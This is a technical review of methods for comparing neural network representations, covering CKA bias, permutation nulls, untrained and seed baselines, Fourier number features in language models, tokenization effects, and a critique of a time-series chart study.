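Debiasing corrects only CKA. A permutation null works for any similarity score, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set out a procedure that they used to recheck claims about vision and language models. The researcher shuffles the rows of Y, recomputes the score, and repeats this K times. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

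Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles. They sorted the 200 shuffled scores and the real score in ascending order and took the 191st of the 201 as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if the real score s is above τ and zero otherwise, so a perfect score stays at 1.

The CKA between the original bits and the copy with its first bit tripled is 0.78. Four inputs can be shuffled in only 24 ways, so we can check them all. Eight shuffles give 0.78, eight give 0.70 and eight give 0.08, so the p-value is 1/3. Four inputs are too few to distinguish this match from chance, even though one table is a stretched copy of the other.

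Searching over layers also inflates scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which tends to be higher for deeper models because there are more pairs. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models and found that this maximum rose as the number of layers went from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair separately did not fix the problem, but calibrating the maximum itself did. They repeatedly applied the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recorded the highest score each time, and compared the real maximum with these shuffled maxima.

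A permutation test also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if the two representations are unrelated. If a dataset contains several versions of each item, the shuffles have to preserve that grouping.

### Too few units, and a distance without bias

Recording only some of the units can make a score too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that this multiplies the debiased CKA by about

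1/√((1 + (γ_X − 1)/N_X)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/N_Y)),

where N_X and N_Y are the numbers of recorded units and γ_X and γ_Y are the participation ratios of the full populations. In one of their examples, two populations with ratios of 300 have a true CKA of 1, but the formula predicts a score of 0.40 when a researcher records 200 units from each. The cause is again a comparison of something with itself, this time a unit in the denominator. The estimator that Chun and colleagues propose leaves those terms out.

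What counts as an error depends on the question. Two unrelated random tables with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units have an ordinary CKA of about 0.5. This falls toward 0 with more inputs for the same units, because the units have nothing in common, and rises toward 1 with more units for the same inputs, because both populations represent all inputs as equally unrelated. Researchers can usually record every unit of an artificial network, so they mostly need to worry about the number of inputs, but in a brain they also have to worry about the number of units.

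The Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) of Xiong and colleagues avoids the bias from sampling both inputs and units. Let k(u, u') and h(u, u') be the centred inner products that two systems assign to inputs u and u', averaged over units. The squared distance is the average of (k − h)² over pairs of inputs. Its unbiased estimator omits every term that pairs an input or a unit with itself.

CKA has no such estimator, as a small example shows. Suppose every unit in system X follows the same wave across inputs. Each unit in system Y follows that wave with probability p, and otherwise follows a second, uncorrelated wave. The true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). The only information about p in the recorded units of Y is how many follow the first wave, so the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial, so no estimator can be right on average for every p. The squared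 CKD is the polynomial 2(1 − p)², so this argument does not rule out such an estimator for it.

Xiong and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimator's variance. With M inputs and ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y, the variance is at most

C(CKD² · ε + ε²).

The constant C depends on how extreme the units' responses can be, but the rate does not depend on the number of input dimensions. With 100 inputs and 100 units from each system, ε is 0.03. Using 10,000 inputs with the same number of units reduces it only to 0.0201, while using 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units from each system reduces it to 0.003. The paper therefore recommends recording about as many units as inputs.

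The theorem assumes that the recorded units are independent random draws from a population. Unlike CKA, CKD depends on scale, which makes it awkward to use for comparing encodings. Xiong and colleagues recommend using several measures together and do not present CKD as a general replacement for CKA.

### Noise and the number of training examples

Noise in the training data changes the representations themselves, so a better estimator cannot remove its effect. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate datasets generated by the same rule. Their "sample size" is the number of training examples, not the number of inputs used to compare the networks.

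In their simplest case, the target is a weighted sum of d = 200 input features plus noise, and the network is linear with 100 hidden units. The signal-to-noise ratio S is the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. With small starting weights, each network's hidden layer varies along essentially one direction. If n is the number of training examples and α = n/d, the correlation between the directions that the two networks learn is

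ρ = S/(S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1, and ρ = αS/(S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

Umar and Laio measured alignment by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other. In the linear case their measure equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ², so it rises with ρ. The formula for ρ gives these values:

| Training examples | ρ with S = 1 | ρ with S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
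| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Alignment vanishes at 200 examples, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every noisy target exactly. This requires large weights along directions in which the data barely vary. Those weights mostly reflect noise, which differs between the two datasets. Simulations averaged over 50 runs agreed with the theory.

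Alignment between ReLU networks was also lowest near the point where the number of examples equals the number of weights, but it did not fall to zero. The pattern was similar for convolutional networks trained on separate sets of CIFAR-10 photographs, with random labels as the noise. Better alignment did not always go with better accuracy on new data.

A low score in a comparison of encodings may therefore reflect noisy labels or an unlucky amount of training data. An encoding with more input dimensions may also need more examples to get past the minimum, so the same training set could leave two encodings on opposite sides of it.

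### What the encodings already share

A simple baseline is to apply the similarity measure to the encoded inputs themselves. If two encodings already place the same items close together, two networks can get a high score just by preserving that arrangement.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image classifier, then compared their first layers on 20 photographs. The CKA was 0.99, compared with only 0.95 between the original classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar images. They then used regression to remove the part of each Gram matrix that was predictable from the inputs' Gram matrix. The scores fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair now scored higher, as one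 would expect.

The small sample of 20 photographs may also have inflated the original scores. A drawback of the correction is that the regression also removes any input geometry the network has learned to keep because the task needs it.

### Why untrained networks inherit input geometry

To see what the architecture adds, researchers need to feed each encoding into an untrained network with random weights, because comparing the raw encodings leaves out the architecture.

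In a linear layer with N units and independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/N, each unit applies its own random weights w to both inputs, x and y. The expected product of its two outputs, (w · x)(w · y), is (x · y)/N. The sum of these products over all N units is x · y on average, with a random error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A wide random layer therefore approximately preserves lengths and angles, a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

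ReLUs distort the angles in a predictable way. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, give the formula for a fully connected layer. If the cosine of the angle between two inputs is r, the cosine between their outputs is about

(√(1 − r²) + (π − arccos r) r)/π.

This turns a cosine of −1 into 0, 0 into 0.32 and 0.5 into 0.61, and leaves 1 unchanged. Every nonzero angle shrinks, but the order of the angles stays the same. In convolutional layers, Nachum and colleagues found that the cosines between natural photographs barely changed, which they attribute to the photographs' large, nearly uniform patches. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that deep random networks preserve enough of the data's structure that the original inputs can be recovered from the features.

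For the four values, the formula predicts a CKA of 0.97 between the bits and a wide, untrained ReLU layer that receives them, and 0.93 between that layer and a second such layer that receives one-hot vectors. The CKA between the two raw encodings is 0.82, so a researcher who skipped the untrained baseline might attribute the increase to 0.93 to learning.

Untrained networks also resemble one another in practice. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how many nearest neighbours two networks share. Pairs of untrained vision models shared 83% on average when they had the same architecture, and about 54% when they came from different families. Trained models shared very few neighbours with untrained ones, so training had changed the geometry.

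Untrained networks are often much worse than trained ones at predicting brain activity and behaviour. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), features shared among untrained models predicted activity in a high-level visual area of macaques with a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.36 for features shared among trained models. The untrained models' features predicted 35% of human similarity judgments, barely above the 33% expected by chance, while the trained models' features predicted 44%.

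The untrained baseline needs exactly the same processing as the trained networks. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, reported that an untrained network matched an early visual area of the human brain better than a trained one did. The paper now carries a notice that this result is not robust. According to *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), the ranking depends on a normalisation step. Without it, the distances between image representations mostly reflect how strongly each image activates the network overall, especially in the untrained network. In a regression-based comparison, the trained network matched better in every version tested.

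### Variation between seeds

Two networks trained with the same encoding but different random seeds will not match perfectly, and a comparison across encodings has to allow for this. The difference between seeds varies widely. *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (2025) trained ten networks of each architecture and found a CKA of 0.9 to 1 between seeds for ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks. The scores were lower for graph metanetworks, which take other networks' weights as input. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) shows models that differed only in seed, but whose representations became visibly different early in pretraining and stayed that way.

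*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) used this baseline to compare two pretraining methods. Models with different pretraining had an average similarity of about 0.80, while two models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had about 0.89. Without the second number, 0.80 might have looked like close agreement. However, the baseline does not include variation from repeating the pretraining.

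Seed baselines should cover both encodings, since one may give more consistent results across seeds than the other. If the networks trained on different encodings also saw different training examples, the two networks in each seed pair should too, because Umar and Laio's results show that different examples alone can lower alignment.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher trains networks on encodings A and B of the same items and compares their hidden layers with CKA. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

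| Comparison | CKA | Conclusion after adding this row |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A and trained on B | 0.78 | The networks learned similar representations |
| The same, with shuffled inputs (95th percentile) | 0.30 | Chance does not explain the match |
| Raw A and raw B | 0.40 | Training seems to have made the representations more alike |
| Untrained with A and untrained with B | 0.74 | Most of the similarity was there before training |
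| Two seeds trained on A, or two trained on B | 0.93 | Changing the encoding matters more than changing the seed |

If the seed pairs had scored 0.79, the researcher would have had little evidence that the encoding mattered. The researcher also needs to run several seeds before concluding that training caused the rise from 0.74 to 0.78, since scores may vary by that much between runs.

The last row does not prove that the networks learned different things from A and B. Two untrained networks that receive the same encoding might score 0.99. In that case, the gap between same-encoding and cross-encoding pairs would have shrunk from 0.25 before training to 0.15 afterwards, and what remains could come from the original encodings.

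## Numbers in language models: tokenization, Fourier peaks and readable structure

In experiments on modular addition, the researcher chooses how to encode the residues. A language model reads numbers as text that a tokenizer has split into tokens, and tokenizers split numbers differently. Llama 3 has one token for every integer from 0 to 999, so 99 and 100 are one token each. Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit, so 99 is two tokens and 100 is three. Mistral also uses one token per digit but adds a token for a leading space, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). Model families have also changed their approach, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that early Llama models split numbers into single digits.

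Despite these differences, researchers keep finding the same periodic patterns in how language models represent numbers. They could come from the tokenizer, the training text, or the arithmetic the model performs.

### Periodic patterns in pretrained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) took the Fourier transform of GPT-2-XL's number embeddings, arranged in numerical order, and found prominent waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To test whether the model used such waves, they fine-tuned it to add numbers up to 260, reaching 99.7% accuracy, and then filtered waves out of its layers' outputs. Removing slow waves from the MLP layers, which process each token separately, cut accuracy to 36% and caused errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing fast waves from the attention layers, which move information between tokens,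 cut accuracy to 78% and caused errors smaller than 6. The model evidently uses slow waves to represent the rough size of the answer and fast waves to represent its last digit.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described the whole pattern with one formula. They fitted the language model GPT-J's activations for a number a as a weighted sum of a itself and of cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a generalised helix. They then replaced the activations for a different number with the fitted ones and measured how much the score of the correct sum rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix, 6.13 with the same number of principal components and 8.34 with the real activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain its success. On three of five other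 tasks, including integer division, the principal components did better than the helix.

Both of these studies used numbers that fit in one token. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) compared Llama 3 8B with Mistral 7B, which reads one digit at a time. For each digit of a number, Levy and Geva trained a probe to map the activations to one of ten positions on a circle. The probes recovered all the digits of 91% of unseen numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%. Llama therefore represents the digits of 417 even though it receives the number as a single token that doesn't show them.

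The evidence that Llama uses these circles is weaker. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by 5, but the model's output changed exactly as intended only 10–15% of the time. About half the outputs were close to the intended number. The two models also differ in more than their tokenizers, so their agreement doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization.

### Why a Fourier peak is not enough

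Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language-trained model they examined, including Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

The Fourier peaks probably arise largely because round numbers are common in text. A list with a 1 at every multiple of 10 and a 0 everywhere else has equal power at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and an embedding table can easily learn such a pattern. The language models that Fu and colleagues trained themselves also used the embedding vectors to score candidates for the next token, and common tokens need higher scores.

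Their main theorem concerns what the peaks imply about remainders. Sort the numbers 0 to N − 1 into T classes by their remainder after division by T, where T divides N. The between-class scatter S_B is the covariance matrix of the T class averages. The within-class scatter S_W is the covariance of the embeddings around their own class averages. A wave that repeats every T numbers has the same value for every member of a class, so its Fourier coefficient depends only on the class averages. If Φ_T is the total power of all such waves, leaving out the constant one, then

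tr S_B = Φ_T / N.

If Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide, so no linear probe can be perfect. The theorem states that no linear probe can even beat chance, which is slightly too strong. For example, suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The embeddings of the even and odd numbers both average zero, but the rule "odd if positive" classifies four of the six numbers correctly. Logistic regression, the type of linear probe used in the study, does stay at chance when fitted to all the numbers, because equal probabilities for every class already minimise its loss.

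The other half of the theorem states that Φ_T can be as large as you like while linear probes stay arbitrarily close to chance. The proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate,

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A alone determines Φ_T, and B alone determines the spread within each class. Take T = 10, N = 1,000 and A = 1. With B = 0.001, the numbers form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit. With B = 10, the formula reduces to e(n) = n, the ordinary number line. A linear classifier can cut a line into at most ten intervals for ten classes, and along this line the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times, so it can be right for at most 10.9% of the numbers. Φ_10 is 8,250 in both cases.

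This proof is about power, though, and the number line has a smooth spectrum with no peak at period 10. A real peak can also mislead. Suppose one coordinate is 0.3·cos(2πn/10) plus independent random noise of variance 1. With 1,000 numbers, the expected power at period 10 is 1,000 · 0.3²/4 + 1 = 23.5, compared with 1 at other frequencies. The peak is obvious, but the wave accounts for only 4% of the variance, and the best guess at the last digit from this coordinate is right about 12% of the time. This is because the Fourier transform combines data from all the numbers, while a probe classifies each number from its own embedding.

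Real embeddings have many coordinates, so a probe can look for a direction v in which the classes are well separated. Fu and colleagues measure the best achievable separation by the largest value of

(v^T S_B v) / (v^T S_W v).

The Fourier spectrum gives the total of S_B over all directions. A probe needs the classes to differ along directions where numbers of the same class are similar, and the spectrum doesn't show whether they do.

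### Same text, different networks

To test this, Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, using Llama 3's tokenizer. They report probe accuracy as Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect classification scores 100%. For the last digit, a κ of 85% means the probe is right about 87% of the time.

| Network | κ, odd or even | κ, last digit |
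|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | chance | chance |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |

All the models had Fourier peaks. The plain LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its separation between last digits along the best direction was about a hundred times smaller. Its periodic differences were mostly along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also varied a lot.

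The LSTM had 101 million weights outside the embedding table, compared with the Transformer's 189 million. Size is unlikely to be the explanation, because residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and need no new weights, were enough to make the remainders partly readable. The optimizer mattered less than the architecture. Switching from Muon to AdamW lowered the Transformer's κ for the last digit from 85% to 72%, but raised it from 77% to 80% for Mamba-2, another recurrent network.

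Fu and colleagues then kept the Transformer and the optimizer fixed, and changed what the model could learn from the text.

| Change during training | κ, last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72% |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45% |
| Context limited to two tokens | 41% |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29% |
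| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The Fourier spectra were nearly identical in all eight cases, so token frequencies are enough to produce the peaks. Readable remainders, however, depend on the words and other numbers that appear near each number, and neither source of information fully accounts for them. Replacing the numbers with a sequence from elsewhere preserves how numbers follow one another but breaks their connection to the surrounding words. Preventing numbers from interacting preserves their connection to the words but breaks the connection between numbers. The remainders stay partly readable in both cases.

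The last row is also the right baseline for interpreting a Fourier peak. An untrained network is too weak a baseline because random embeddings have a flat spectrum, so nearly any training on text would seem to have taught the model something about arithmetic.

In eight public models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was at least 98% for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. For remainders modulo 7, it was at or near chance in seven of the models but reached 84% in DeepSeek-V3, the largest. Llama 3 8B reached nearly 100% for remainders modulo 3, although only periods 2, 5 and 10 stand out consistently across models. The theory allows for this because the power at a period has to be above zero but does not have to stand out.

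Fu and colleagues also probed the last-token activations for numbers of up to six digits, and again found near-perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. The last token always contains the last digit, which is enough to determine all three remainders, although they present this as a harder test because the last token doesn't determine the whole number.

### Geometry from language statistics

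If readable structure comes from co-occurrence, the statistics of the text should predict its shape. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work this out for word embeddings such as word2vec. These methods approximately factorise a table whose entry for words i and j is

log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is how often the two words occur near each other and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies.

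Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table unchanged, so its eigenvectors are Fourier waves, as they were for shifted templates in modular addition, and the embeddings of the months are made of sines and cosines. If the association between months decays exponentially and slowly with distance, a wave's variance is roughly proportional to 1/k², where k is its number of cycles per year. The once-a-year wave then has about four times the variance of the twice-a-year wave, so a plot of the top two principal components shows a circle. Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve with ripples for them. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

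The circle remained when the researchers erased all information about which months occur together. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and ten of them were enough to recover the order of the months. Similarly, in the number experiments, last digits stayed partly readable when no two numbers could interact.

This theory does not account for the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, because the table divides out the frequencies of single words, and those frequencies alone produce the peaks. An association that fades smoothly with distance would also give a smooth spectrum. The last digit would be readable only if numbers that share a last digit appeared in similar contexts, as prices ending in 9 might.

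Tokenization also affected these results. Gemma tokenizes each digit separately, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unusually similar. For US state names, the strongest component in Gemma separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left that component out of their maps because it reflected the tokenizer rather than geography.

Even when a circle reflects meaning, the model may compute with something else. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could rotate August by half a turn. When the researchers transplanted the relevant activations from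 a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never output a month. At the position where the model produces its answer, a circle of months became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18.

### Addition with one token or several

Text contains many signals at once, so Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers from random weights only on addition. In one setup, the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into several tokens of up to three digits each. In the other, no number or sum exceeded 999, so each was a single token. They ran each setup with both the Muon and AdamW optimizers, using two random seeds.

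With several tokens per number, both Muon and AdamW produced sharp Fourier peaks and near-perfect probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. With single tokens, the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the seed. Muon produced peaks at frequencies unrelated to those remainders. Under AdamW, one seed showed grokking, and the other never fully fitted its training data. Probes stayed near chance in all the single-token runs, so the AdamW run that generalised apparently did so without readable remainders.

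The explanation lies in what the model has to output. Take 417,803 + 295,464 = 713,267, with each number split into two tokens. The last output token is 267, the remainder of 803 + 464 after division by 1,000. The one before it is 713, which is 417 + 295 plus a carry of 1. In general,

c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000,

so each output token is the answer to a modular addition problem. (This requires the chunks to line up by place value, as they do when all the numbers have nine digits.) The model scores possible outputs with its embedding vectors, so the task acts directly on their geometry. When every sum is below 1,000, nothing ever wraps around. The training data would look the same if the task were addition modulo 1,111.

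The frequencies of modulus 1,000 are not interchangeable, unlike those of a prime modulus. Renaming the residues can turn a wave that repeats every ten numbers only into another wave with the same period. Some periods can therefore be easier to learn than others, and Zhou and colleagues point out that short ones have an advantage. A wave of period 2 only has to separate even numbers from odd ones, while a wave as long as the whole number range places neighbouring numbers almost at the same point, which makes them hard to separate.

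The periods also depend on the base. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases.

| Base | Remainders that a linear probe could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | modulo 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | modulo 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

They attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem. A digit in base 15 is fully determined by its remainders modulo 3 and 5, so the problem splits into two smaller ones, but base 16 can't be split this way. This explanation seems incomplete. In base 16 as in base 10, the parity of a sum depends only on the parity of its inputs, so a wave of period 2 was available in both. The theorem explains why that wave could not be part of a full solution built from small independent pieces, but not why the model failed to learn it at all.

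### What else changes with the tokenizer

The two addition setups differ in the size of the numbers and the supply of problems, as well as in the number of tokens. One has numbers up to 999,999,999 and a practically unlimited supply of problems, while the other has numbers up to 999 and about 500,000 distinct problems, which each model saw roughly a thousand times. Either difference could affect what the model learns.

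An experiment in the appendix removes both differences. Fu and colleagues trained models on the same six-digit addition task with two tokenizers, one that split numbers into chunks of three digits and one that gave most numbers a single token. Only the model with three-digit chunks developed the peaks and readable remainders. This is much better evidence that tokenization matters, but the single-token vocabulary needs hundreds of thousands of number tokens instead of a thousand, so training updates each embedding far less often. If the single-token model also failed to learn addition, its lack of structure might just reflect that failure.

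Zhou and colleagues had found something similar at a smaller scale. GPT-2-XL, trained from scratch on single-token sums, reached 94% accuracy without any Fourier peaks and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54%. When they gave it a better encoding of the same numbers, using fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached 100% with all five random seeds.

Changing a language model's tokenizer changes both its inputs and its outputs, much as changing the template in modular addition also changed the target. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated the two by training small Transformers on three-digit addition with all four combinations of input and output tokens. They wrote the digits in reverse order so that carries move in the direction of writing. The table gives the average accuracy of the five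 best models for each combination.

| Input numbers | Output number | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | One token per digit | 100% |
| One token | One token per digit | 98.6% |
| One token per digit | One token | 98.9% |
| One token | One token | 85.3% |

They conclude, mainly from the training curves, that output tokens cause the differences and input tokens hardly matter. A model that outputs digits chooses among ten options at a time and gets a separate error signal for each digit, while one that outputs a single token chooses among a thousand and gets no credit for a partly correct answer.

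Their probes support this. Just before the answer began, models that output one digit at a time represented only the first digit, while models that output a single token represented all three digits by the last layer. An analyst comparing these activations might conclude that some models plan ahead and others don't, when the difference came from the required output format.

The inputs do seem to matter in some of their results, though. Among models that output a single token, splitting the inputs into digits raised accuracy from 85% to 99%. The effect on representations was larger when the researchers wrote the digits in normal order, where the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from later ones. In models that had to output the same digits, a probe for the second digit, applied before the model had written anything, was right 29% of the time with digit inputs and 69% with single-token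 inputs.

Baeumel and colleagues did not measure Fourier spectra, so their experiment doesn't show whether periods 2, 5 and 10 arise before or after tokenization. It does suggest caution in comparing models that tokenize numbers differently. They surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning in language models and found that 83 compared such models without mentioning the difference. Tokenization also affects performance. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), small models trained from scratch did better with single-digit tokens than with three-digit ones.

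The arrangement of an encoding can also affect what an intervention finds. In *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) encoded integers as fixed waves whose periods are powers of primes, grouped the waves into one row for each prime, and trained networks to add modulo one of the primes. Setting that prime's row to zero lowered accuracy by 54 to 93 percentage points, while removing any other row had little effect. When they shuffled the same waves across the rows and trained again, removing a row originally assigned to another prime lowered accuracy by 14 to 46 points, because the useful waves were spread over many rows. They used only one random seed, but the contrast is large. Although both encodings contained the same information, only the grouped one gave the networks parts that an analyst could match to primes.

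## Time series drawn as charts and permutations written in six notations

Changing a language model's tokenizer usually changes both its input and its output format. Drawing the same time series as different charts changes only the input, because the network has to give the same class label for every chart. Permutations, the ways of reordering a list, are another controlled case. Mathematicians write them in several standard notations, each of which makes different properties easy to read.

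### Four charts of the same series

Sooraj and colleagues drew every series in 31 datasets as a line chart, an area chart, a bar chart and a scatter chart. The datasets come from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification. For each dataset and chart type, they trained a convolutional network on 128 × 128 pixel images. They used the same architecture, Adam settings and early-stopping rule throughout and did not tune anything for individual datasets.

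Averaged over the datasets, the best chart type was only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the worst. No chart type was best throughout, so larger differences on single datasets may partly cancel in the average. The CKA between networks trained on different charts varied far more:

| Dataset | Charts compared | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | All pairs | 0.89–0.98 |
| GunPoint and Yoga | Area and bar | 0.86–0.96 |
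| GunPoint and Yoga | Line and scatter | 0.67–0.79 |
| FordB | All pairs | 0.44–0.69 |

Sooraj and colleagues conclude that networks learn much the same representation from any type of chart when the dataset is simple, but different representations when it is complex. The area and bar scores have a simpler explanation. A Yoga series has 426 time steps, so a bar chart 128 pixels wide fits more than three bars into each column of pixels and looks very much like an area chart.

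### High similarity without accuracy

The Wine networks apparently learned nothing useful. Wine has two classes, and the best chart type had a reported accuracy of 50.00%, or 27 of the 54 test series. A network that gave every series the same label would do as well. The best methods that work on the raw numbers reach almost 90%, so the two classes can be distinguished.

So the high CKA on Wine can't show that the networks found the same class structure in all four charts. Chance alone probably doesn't explain it either, because with 54 inputs, shuffled pairs would average 0.89 only if both networks spread their variance almost evenly over about 47 directions. More likely, the networks preserved similarities already present in the images. Wine's series are spectra with nearly the same shape, and a curve that sits slightly higher than the others does so in every type of chart. Comparing untrained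 networks would test this, but Sooraj and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The low scores on FordB are also hard to interpret. One or two principal components accounted for 90% of the variance in these networks. With only one component, CKA would equal the squared correlation between the two networks' main directions, so scores of 0.44 to 0.69 would mean correlations of 0.66 to 0.83. Two networks trained on the same chart from different seeds might score no higher, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

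### The Yoga probes

To test whether features transfer between chart types, Sooraj and colleagues froze each network and trained a logistic regression on its features. On Yoga, this probe scored 0.99 to 1.00 when the chart type stayed the same and 0.55 to 0.76 when it changed. They interpret the gap as a sign that each network specialised in its own chart type.

But the same paper reports an accuracy of 49.80% for the best Yoga network, which is no better than guessing between two classes. It is strange that a probe succeeds almost perfectly where the network fails, because a network's output layer is normally also a linear classifier working on much the same features.

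One possible explanation is that the researchers scored the probe on the same series they had fitted it to. Yoga has 300 training series. *VTBench* (Venkatesan, Chen and Liu, 2026) describes two small chart-reading networks from the same laboratory, and the larger has 256 output features. With that many features, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 300 points. An accuracy of 99% on unseen series would also be surprising, since leading methods score in the low nineties on Yoga. Alternatively, the 49.80% may come from a separate training run that failed. If the probe scores come from the fitted series, part of the gap between charts is memorisation, and the probe's accuracy might have fallen just as far on new series drawn as the same chart.

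The description of the transfer test also fits two procedures. The researchers may have fed each network a type of chart it had never seen, or they may have applied a probe trained on one network's features to another network's features. The second procedure would fail even for two networks trained on identical images from different seeds, because the units of separately trained networks do not correspond. For the same reason, features from two seeds would probably form separate clusters in the study's two-dimensional maps, just as features from different chart types do.

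### Sensitivity and the number of classes

For each dataset, Sooraj and colleagues also calculated two sensitivity indices, which are 1 minus the average CKA between charts and 1 minus the average probe accuracy between charts. They report that sensitivity correlates more strongly with the number of classes than with the length of the series.

At least part of this follows from how the probe index is defined. A probe that guesses among C equally common classes has an index of 1 − 1/C, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.8 for five. Beef has five classes, so its index of 0.806 is about what guessing would give. The best Beef network also scored at chance, 20.00%. Adiac has the highest index, 0.883, but it has 37 classes, so its probes were right more than four times as often as chance.

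The CKA index does not have this flaw, and it supports the claim less. Its three highest values are for SharePriceIncrease (two classes), RefrigerationDevices (three) and FordB (two). The paper mistakenly describes FordB as multi-class.

### Shortcuts and legitimate evidence

Sooraj and colleagues use the term "visual encoding hijacking" for representations that follow the style of a chart more than the classes of the series. They distinguish this from legitimate evidence that is specific to one encoding, such as the continuity of a line, the boundaries of bars or the density of points. In a scatter chart, for example, the points spread out where the series is steep, so a network that responds to the gaps is measuring slope, even though a line chart has no such gaps.

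They diagnose hijacking from a combination of low CKA between charts, weak probe transfer, and shifts in the image regions that most affect the network's output. But a network that relied on gaps between points could show all three while using good evidence.

They also damaged the charts by blurring lines and areas, merging bars and fading points. Accuracy fell least for bar charts, by 0.03. The sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable because the kinds of damage differ. The researchers also acknowledge that a drop doesn't show that the damaged feature was irrelevant to the task.

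All the series given to a network are drawn in the same chart style, whatever their class, so the network can't use the most familiar kind of shortcut, which is to predict the label from the style alone. Any feature that helps on new series must vary with the series. A feature might still match the classes by accident in a small training set, but testing on new series would reveal that without any comparison between charts.

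The researchers also tried to redirect the networks' attention during training, which improved accuracy on several datasets where the charts had led to different representations. At least some of these changes look like a switch from one constant answer to another. Accuracy rose from 40.62% to 59.38% on Herring and fell from 57.07% to 42.93% on SonyAIBORobotSurface1. Both datasets have two classes, and each pair of accuracies adds up to exactly 100%, as it would if the network gave every series one label before the change and the other label afterwards.

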